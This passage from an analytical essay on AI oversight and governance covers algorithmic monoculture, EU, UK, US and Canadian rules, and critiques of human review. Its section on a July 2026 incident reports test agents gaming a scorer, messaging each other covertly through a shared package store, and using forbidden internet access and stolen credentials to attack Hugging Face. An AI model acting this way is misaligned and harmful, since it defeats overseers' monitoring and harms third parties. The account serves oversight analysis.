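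*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) raises a different objection, which applies directly to the ten employers. It argues that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. For example, two firms might each hire one person from a pool of three candidates, with every ranking equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, a candidate is left out when it ranks her last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own, she is left out in 12 of the 36 combinations of rankings. Her chance of having no job is one in three both times. More people would be excluded only if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, however many people that was.

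This is a good objection to any claim that monoculture causes unemployment. The ten employers' rejections are still mistakes, but someone else gets each job. Monoculture also had a benefit in Kim and colleagues' simulated market with fixed vacancies. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that, in the hiring market it models, monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

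The objection is much weaker where the number of good decisions isn't limited, as in medical diagnosis. If a CT tool misses a patient's bleed and she seeks a second opinion at a hospital that relies on the same tool, she may get the same wrong answer, and no other patient benefits.

Hedden and Raghavan take another objection to monoculture more seriously, which is that several different algorithms together contain more information than one and give unusual candidates more chances to prove themselves. One could combine the algorithms into a single better one, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical. They also think monoculture may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because one algorithm produces all the decisions. But this requires someone to know that all the firms use the same algorithm, and an overseer at one firm has no particular reason to know that.

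Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that started this debate and both of the sceptical ones. The disagreement is about how often correlated failure occurs and how much harm it does. Neither side could settle it with data from one employer.

### When systems interact

In the examples so far, each system works alone. AI agents can also affect one another, and then a harm may arise even if no single agent makes an obvious error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts these failures by the agents' goals:

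- *Miscoordination*: the agents have compatible goals but get in each other's way. For example, the booking agents of several clinics might all send patients to the one scanner that appears to be free.
- *Conflict*: the agents' goals differ, and they fail to cooperate where cooperation would be better for everyone. Two hospitals' purchasing agents might hoard a scarce drug.
- *Collusion*: the agents cooperate when people want them to compete or to work separately. Shops' pricing agents might keep prices high without any agreement between the owners.

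The overseer of one pricing agent would see it match a competitor's price, which is normal business. Only someone who could compare several shops' prices would see that no shop ever undercuts another. Hammond and colleagues list conditions that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, networks through which a fault can spread, and groups of agents that together acquire abilities or goals that no member has.

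### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents did together what they could not have done separately. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

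METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents assigned tasks to one another, and some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task but gave the others information. From the testers' point of view this was collusion, because agents that were meant to work alone had cooperated against the purpose of the test.

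Several people had noticed parts of the problem before anyone saw the whole. The dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent use an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's incident responders | Traced an alert to agents in the same security test, but advised that nobody needed to stop it |
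| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of the package store, shut it down and closed the known gaps; testing resumed two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Received a new alert, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies | Found that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations |

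Oversight of individual agents could have helped, because someone watching a single agent could have noticed that something was wrong. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning, which OpenAI records as text, that it was outside their task. OpenAI says the automated monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

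But one agent's record would not have shown that hundreds of others were doing the same, or that they were giving each other instructions. Nobody could have read all the records in time. METR had about 1,300, each extremely long, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". Only someone who could compare many runs and look at the shared message store could have seen the pattern.

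OpenAI was in a position to do this because it owned all the agents and the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The responders on 27 June had found agents using the store as a message board, so they had the information but misjudged the risk. OpenAI says that even after the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognise how much the agents' communication mattered. Like the safety committee of the fifty-hospital chain, a company-wide security team with the power to stop every test would answer to the owner of the systems it oversees.

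The last step, linking the attack to OpenAI's agents, required evidence from both companies. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Two employers could discover a shared error in the same way, by comparing lists of rejected applicants.

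### Ways to see across systems

To test for correlated failure, a regulator could send the same invented applications to many employers' screening tools and count how many applications every tool rejects. This would avoid one privacy problem, because nobody would have to assemble real people's job applications in a single database. The test need not take much computing. Bone and colleagues put 121,600 prompts to each model, and the final run took about 24 hours on a single specialised chip. But the test would leave out the recruiters who oversee the tools, and the example of the ten employers shows how much they can change the result. To include them, the regulator would have to send the applications to the employers themselves and take up their recruiters' time. Employers would also have to give the regulator access to their tools, and some would object that this exposes trade secrets.

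In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed *agent identifiers*, real-time monitoring and activity logs for interacting agents. An identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions that lets others see that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly who developed it and who is using it. A website that received strange requests from hundreds of agents could then tell whether the requests came from one source and whom to contact. In the Hugging Face case, the company's investigation turned up the address of an OpenAI server, which served as an accidental identifier.

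A deliberate identification scheme might not have done much better in July. The agents used other people's credentials and sent some of their traffic through outside services, so they could have dropped any removable label. Identifiers are more useful for agents that stay within their permissions, such as the shops' pricing agents.

Labels that identify AI agents threaten privacy. If the same label follows a person's agent from a clinic to a job site to a lawyer, anyone who can combine the records learns a great deal about that person. Chan and colleagues recognise this danger and the power such records could give whoever holds them. One compromise would be a label that names only the developer and a case number, with the user's identity available only under a court order. That protects users better but slows investigations. Someone who runs an open model on her own computer may have no company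 to issue the label.

Companies could also share data about incidents. A duty to report only serious incidents would probably have missed the events of May and June, which seemed minor at the time. A wider duty would catch more such events, but it would also produce thousands of trivial reports that someone has to read. Reports that describe unrepaired security flaws can also help attackers. OpenAI privately told the maker of the package store about one such flaw on 6 July. This protected other users of the software, but other AI developers did not learn from it that agents had begun to coordinate.

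Openness also has drawbacks for the company that practises it. METR's investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR has since called for independent investigations that would also examine whether copies of a model colluded. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early ones could give other companies the basic facts sooner.

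## How laws separate the two, and where they mix them

A company can sometimes avoid a rule about AI by involving a person in the decision. The more a law allows this, the less it separates human oversight of a single system from governance of the ecosystem. The high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act don't allow it, because they require human oversight in addition to their other requirements. But under the EU's data protection law and one paragraph of the AI Act, a person's involvement can remove a safeguard.

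### What providers design and deployers staff

The AI Act divides human oversight of a high-risk system between the company that makes it and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 binds the provider. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must allow an overseer to:

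- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state

Most people think of human oversight as the last two powers, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full. The first three concern what the overseer knows.

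Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers can otherwise organise their staff as they like, provided they carry out the measures the provider has indicated.

The developer of the CT tool has to provide a way to dismiss a flag and an explanation of where the tool tends to fail. The hospital has to find a radiologist with the training and authority to use both. Each requirement depends on the other, because an override button doesn't help a trainee who isn't allowed to contradict the software, and a senior radiologist can't correct a report that the tool has already sent.

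Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, the two articles cover power and knowledge fairly well, address self-control only through awareness of automation bias, and leave out the overseer's intentions. They also don't mention time. A hospital could appoint a fully trained radiologist, give her ten seconds per scan, and argue that it had complied. A court might reply that she lacked the necessary support, but the text does not settle the question.

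Article 26 also gives deployers duties that do not concern single outputs and that apply however good their overseers are. If a hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and alert the provider and the authority. A public body that finds its chosen system missing from the EU database must not use it.

The Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), loosened a related rule. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains in the consolidated text of July 2026, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

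### Two people for one face

The Act also sets a minimum number of overseers for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, given in recital 73, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

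Suppose each verifier rejects 80 per cent of wrong matches and 5 per cent of right ones. If they judge independently, only 4 per cent of wrong matches get past both (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20 per cent for a single verifier. But they also confirm only about 90 per cent of right matches (0.95 × 0.95) instead of 95 per cent. If the second verifier always copies the first, 20 per cent of wrong matches still get through. The word "separately" suggests independent judgement, but two people who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

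The rule has a large exception. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site, it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. One practical argument for the exception is that a small border post may not have a second trained officer at night. But a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest, so the exception can remove the second check where an error is especially harmful.

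Police who use such a system on recorded footage to find a suspect have further duties under Article 26(10). They need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. They may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. They must also report their use of it every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

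This provision combines both levels but keeps them distinct. The detective who checks a match oversees one output, and the authorities that read the annual reports can see how often the police in their country use these systems. The judge is harder to place because she belongs to an outside institution but decides on a single search. If she refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the data, even if the detective checked the match carefully.

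### Dates without a standard

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26, among other duties, so they will apply to hiring software and facial recognition only from December 2027 and to the CT tool only from August 2028. Older systems whose design has not changed are exempt unless they are intended for public authorities. In that case, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

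Providers were also supposed to have a technical standard on human oversight by now. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write such standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), by the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

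The standard on human oversight does not seem close to ready. In May 2026, the law blog Data Protection Report counted three draft standards that had reached public enquiry, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, but its May 2026 draft covers only classification. For now, a developer has to work out alone what would allow a radiologist to oversee its tool "effectively". Manheim and Homewood criticised the Act for leaving that question to standards bodies, which have not answered it either.

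### A person in the process does not change the class

The CT tool is high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, whereas hiring software is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists hiring as a sensitive use, along with credit scoring, exam marking and others. The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, explain how to apply that list.

In the European Commission's reading, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. A person in the process cannot change that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Human oversight is instead one of the law's requirements for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report sums this up by saying there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

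Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants while a recruiter reads every CV and makes every decision. The software is high-risk, just as it would be if it sent out the rejections by itself. The recruiter's care affects whether the employer complies with Article 26, but not whether the provider has to test, document and register the product.

There are good reasons for this clear legal separation between the two levels. The provider classifies the system before selling it, when it cannot know whether its customers' recruiters will read the CVs or just click through. Even careful recruiters at ten companies would not see that the same applicants were failing at all ten. If their care took the software out of the class, the duties that help authorities detect this pattern would no longer apply.

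The separation is not complete. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk class if the system only does one of the following:

- carries out a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already finished
- finds patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
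- prepares the ground for an assessment

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They cannot use it for systems that profile people, or for regulated products such as the CT tool.

Human involvement counts here only as evidence of how little the system does. In the draft's example of visa applications, software may file documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it labels a document "less useful", because that is a judgement on the evidence. Data Protection Report gives a similar example from hiring, in which software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt, but software that works out the qualifications by itself is not. The Commission does not accept that a system is merely preparatory if it recommends an outcome in a specific case, even though a person decides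 afterwards.

The third condition gives a person the most influence over classification, because human review is part of the exemption. The Act's example is software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. If the software flags an unusually low mark on an essay and the school then raises the mark, the software can still be exempt if someone has reviewed the case properly. The Commission says the reviewer must consider the software's result together with everything that went into the original mark, and the software must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

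A head teacher who accepts every flag does not meet this test. But the provider claims the exemption before any school has used the product, based on a review it can only describe in the instructions. If many schools then review flags carelessly, the exemption depends on careful review that isn't happening.

National authorities can check the exemption because the provider must document its reasons, supply its assessment if they ask for it, and register the exempt system in the EU database. The Omnibus simplified this registration but did not abolish it. The exemption therefore relies on human review at the process level and on a public register at the ecosystem level.

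### Linked systems count as one

A provider might also try to leave the high-risk class by dividing its product into harmless pieces. One module could extract text from CVs, another remove duplicates, a third rank the applicants, and a fourth schedule interviews with those at the top. Three of the four would probably qualify for the exemption if assessed separately.

The Commission rejects this approach in the draft. If the modules' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the whole arrangement counts as a single AI system for classification, and no module can claim the exemption separately. The same applies to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A function falls outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

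This also matters for human oversight. Someone who watched only the scheduling module would see a calendar of interviews. If the law treats the four modules as one system, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee their combined result.

The rule still concerns what makes up one product. It covers agents that someone has configured for a common high-risk purpose. Ten employers who separately buy tools based on the same language model have no common configuration, so their tools would apparently count as ten separate systems. The pricing agents of competing shops would also remain separate, and pricing goods is not on the high-risk list anyway.

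If a company excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its examples or advertising, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. For example, a chatbot vendor whose brochure shows a hospital sorting emergency patients with the chatbot could not rely on its terms to leave all the duties to the hospital.

All this is still provisional. The European Commission's page of 19 May presents the text as a draft, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early October 2026. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and intends to finish by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since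 only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

By contrast, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

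The word "solely" means that human involvement can remove these protections. Suppose two banks use the same credit model. The first lets the software refuse loans by itself, while the second has an employee look at each score and click "refuse". On a literal reading, only the first bank's customers have rights under Article 22. But if the employee must handle 400 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each and will probably follow the score. The second bank's customers would then get hardly any human attention and have no right under Article 22 to ask for it.

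Legislators had good reasons to limit the rule this way. It protects people from being judged without anyone considering their case, so it isn't needed when a person really does consider it. Without the limit, almost every loan, dismissal or benefit decision that involves a computer would need consent, a contract or a special law. The limit also gives organisations a reason to keep capable people in the process.

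Organisations may use a token reviewer because one costs less than a capable one. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, wrote in guidelines revised in February 2018 that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. It said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This test is sensible, but a rejected customer can't easily tell whether the employee who clicked "refuse" meets it.

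On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign a contract. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score almost always led to refusal.

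The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not use Article 22 against the agency, which knew how it had produced the score. The bank would have to answer for the refusal but might not be able to explain the score.

The judgment makes the employee's click much less important. It also reaches further than oversight inside one bank, because SCHUFA supplies scores to many lenders and a change in its duties affects all their customers. But the Court did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score would surely be relying strongly on the score, but one that asks those applicants for payslips and then refuses 60 of every 100 might not be.

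The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, then replaced its Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, organisations must consider how far they relied on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. This makes it harder for an organisation to claim that a clerk who had 72 seconds made the decision.

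Under the British reform, a company must show more human involvement to avoid the rule on automated decisions, but the rule itself is now less strict. For most personal data, organisations no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent before they automate a significant decision. They must still inform the person, hear her objections, offer human intervention and let her contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

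The EU AI Act's general rules on high-risk systems omit the word "solely". Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, so the employee at the second bank might remove the protection of the GDPR's Article 22, but the model's provider would keep all its duties under the AI Act. Article 86 of the AI Act will also let people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a significant decision based on its output, even if a person made the decision.

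### Text that an editor has reviewed

The AI Act has its own disclosure duty that human involvement can remove. Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. As Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* shows, the duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the publication. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

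DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm with an AI avatar that advises customers on its website. The avatar also generates market commentary, which the firm publishes "without substantive human editorial review". The firm must therefore disclose that AI wrote the commentary. It would not have to do so if an editor reviewed the commentary and the firm took responsibility for it. The provider would still have to design the avatar so that customers know they are talking to a machine, because this exception covers only published text.

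The exception suits journalism. Newspapers use software to draft, shorten and translate, and readers would soon ignore a label that appeared on every article. Editorial responsibility also gives the public someone to hold to account. A person defamed by an article can sue the publisher without knowing who, if anyone, read the draft.

The European Commission (2026) names both conditions in the heading of the relevant section of its July guidelines on Article 50. Its shorter question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, describes the duty as covering text published without human review or editorial control, but leaves out editorial responsibility. A publisher who read only that page could think that a quick check by anyone would exempt the text.

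Review by an editor is an imperfect substitute for the label. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a careful reviewer provides the human consideration that the law is meant to protect. The label, however, lets readers know how a text was produced, and it could also help researchers estimate how much of the news is machine-generated. An editor can correct the facts in an article, but if 1,000 websites each publish 100 reviewed AI articles a day, none of those 100,000 articles needs a label.

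Article 50 does not specify how thorough the review has to be either. DLA Piper's word "substantive" suggests a quick glance would not be enough, but Article 50 does not use that word.

### Three texts from North America

NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, assigns roles, lists its AI systems and decides how to deal with suppliers. Human oversight has a separate place in the framework, Map 3.5, but it depends on governance because the organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes in line with the policies set under Govern.

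But "Govern" refers to what happens inside one organisation, which is more like the work of the hospital's safety committee than that of the regulator. A company can follow the whole framework without any outside body learning that a system has failed, so a reader who equates Govern with governance of the ecosystem would overestimate what the framework provides.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. For high-impact uses, agencies must also test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train staff, ensure suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

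An agency can reach that classification whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the memorandum separates the levels much as the Commission's draft does. However, an official could argue that a risk score is only one of several factors in her decisions, not their "principal basis", and it would take a study of those decisions to show otherwise. The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements, with written reasons. The memorandum governs federal agencies, so it affects AI companies mainly through government purchases.

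Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers federal systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it. A system therefore stays under the directive even if an official signs the decision, whereas her signature might take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, publishes the result, and places the system on one of four levels. Systems on the two lower levels may decide without a person's direct involvement, but a person must make the final decision on the two upper levels. The original version of the directive also required the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve systems on the highest level.

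In Canada, the classification determines how much human oversight a system needs, but oversight also has a small effect on the classification. The questionnaire gives points for measures that reduce risk, including a way for people to override the system. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points can reduce the system's impact score by 15 per cent. A score of 55 would then drop to about 47, moving the system from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. An override is only one of many measures and could not lower the level alone, but it helps a system qualify for a level that requires less human involvement.

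### The instruments compared

In the table, "ecosystem duty" includes any duty that applies across many systems or users, even if it binds only one government's departments.

| Instrument | Human oversight duty | Ecosystem duty | Can one replace the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers design for oversight; deployers assign competent people; two people verify a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Classification, assessment before sale, registration, incident reports | No. Human involvement can only help to show that a system's task is minor enough for an exemption |
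| AI Act, Article 50(4) | None; review is the publisher's choice | Disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Yes. Review together with editorial responsibility removes the duty to disclose |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request, when an organisation relies on contract or consent | Limits on fully automated decisions, which data protection authorities enforce | Yes, if the person has real influence on the decision. After SCHUFA, a score can count as a decision even if a bank employee acts on it |
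| UK data protection law after the 2025 reform | Human intervention on request | Safeguards for all significant automated decisions; stricter limits for sensitive data | Yes, if the involvement is "meaningful" |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Define, assess and document oversight processes (Map 3.5) | None outside the organisation; Govern covers internal policy | No. Oversight processes follow the policies set under Govern |
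| US memorandum M-25-21 | Suitable oversight and trained staff for high-impact uses | Inventories, testing and impact assessments across federal agencies | No, but an agency may argue that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person makes the final decision on Levels III and IV | Published impact assessments across federal departments | Mostly no. An override option can contribute to a lower level |

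## What goes wrong when one is used in place of the other

Article 22 of the GDPR is one of many rules that apply less strictly once a person takes part in a decision. Green found similar rules on several continents and concluded that governments use human oversight to avoid the harder question of whether they should use a particular algorithm at all. His evidence that this happens is fairly strong. It is less clear that officials make this mistake because they confuse human oversight with governance, and clearer terms would help only if that confusion is the cause.

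### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents that discussed how people should use or oversee algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were guidance from official bodies, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about two controversial kinds of risk tool in the United States. One kind predicts whether defendants will offend again. The other, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation on AI and privacy, reading academic and news coverage, and looking for material from the tools' vendors and managers.

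He identified three approaches by looking for the word or phrase that served as each document's central principle, rather than starting with fixed categories.

| Approach | Documents | What they require | Why Green thinks it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20, all of them laws or bills | Limits or extra safeguards when no person takes part | Token involvement can avoid the rule, and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government uses |
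| Emphasise human discretion | 14, ten of them about the two US risk tools | People must be free to override the algorithm | People often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7, five of them guidance | The person can disagree, understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information | No document defines "meaningful", and the suggested remedies, such as explanations, often don't help |

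Twelve of the laws in the first group explicitly let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this leaves people the decision has already harmed to seek the review themselves. Many of them don't know about the right or can't afford to use it, and the harm continues while they wait.

The counts describe Green's collection, not the world's policies in general. Most documents in the discretion group concern tools he chose because they were controversial. He also sorted each document by its approach to human oversight, regardless of its other safeguards. Canada's directive, for example, is in the discretion group despite its published impact assessments.

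Green finds two flaws in these policies. One is that people can't do the oversight they require. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green thinks the task itself is the problem, since an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

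Green mentions evidence against his conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, including a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues later found that people improve on an AI system when they are better than it at the task. Green's conclusion is therefore too general, though it fits the tools that governments buy because they are more accurate than people.

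The other flaw is that these policies make bad algorithms acceptable. Officials and the public feel safe because a person is involved, and agency leaders and vendors can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it called the result only a "second opinion" for its staff to review.

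### Permission before use

Green's alternative, *institutional oversight*, requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses cross a "red line" and should be banned however accurate the algorithm is. Green puts police facial recognition in this group, a political judgement that many police forces would dispute.

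For other uses, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests and on access to the algorithm's code and training data. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency should rely mainly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm may assist them only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

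The agency must also show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public in a laboratory, because such tests are quick and harm nobody, and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency should keep records of overrides and check them for racial disparities. Under this rule, a public hospital would need results from radiologists working with a CT tool before buying it, not just evidence that the software is accurate.

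In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses their reports at a public meeting, then votes. For state and federal agencies, he proposes a version of the US procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it has dealt with them. Courts can then check whether the agency dealt with the comments.

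Green's two flaws include several different mistakes, and they need different remedies. It helps to separate four of them.

### A reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Suppose critics say that an agency's AI tool is inaccurate or that nobody should use it for this purpose, and the agency replies that a trained person reviews every result. The agency has described how it uses the tool, but the critics were questioning whether it should use the tool at all. If everyone accepts the reply, the agency never has to address their objection.

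According to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a person takes part in the decision, yet studies have found that overseers often do the job badly. Adding a reviewer can therefore win public confidence for a tool without improving its results.

The best-known case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant with groups of similar people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores, along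 with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS in his sentencing violated his right to due process in three ways. The developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, so he could not check the accuracy of his scores. The scores were based on data about groups, which he said denied him an individualized sentence. The tool also took his gender into account.

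The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the answers about his criminal history and argue that the scores were wrong, and the court thought that including gender made them more accurate. The court relied on judges' discretion to keep sentencing individual. The state's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court expected judges to use their judgement in the same way.

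The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also list cautions. One is that nobody had yet completed a study to validate the tool on Wisconsin's population, although the corrections department had chosen it for statewide use in 2012. Another is that the developer had designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

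Those two cautions are reasons to doubt the tool itself, and a judge can do little about them in a sentencing hearing. A validation study needs the records of many offenders and several years to see who reoffends. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was in a better position because its ruling bound every trial court in the state. It could have kept COMPAS out of sentencing until someone had done the study. It wrote that places using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, but it ordered a set of warnings for judges, which left each judge to deal with the problem case by case.

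Green thinks the ruling contradicts itself. Scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may only confirm a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway. This is a little too strong, since the court also allowed judges to use the scores to set conditions of supervision, such as drug tests, or to find low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, and those uses would change outcomes. But it is hard to see how a judge can use a score to keep someone out of prison without using it to decide whether to imprison them.

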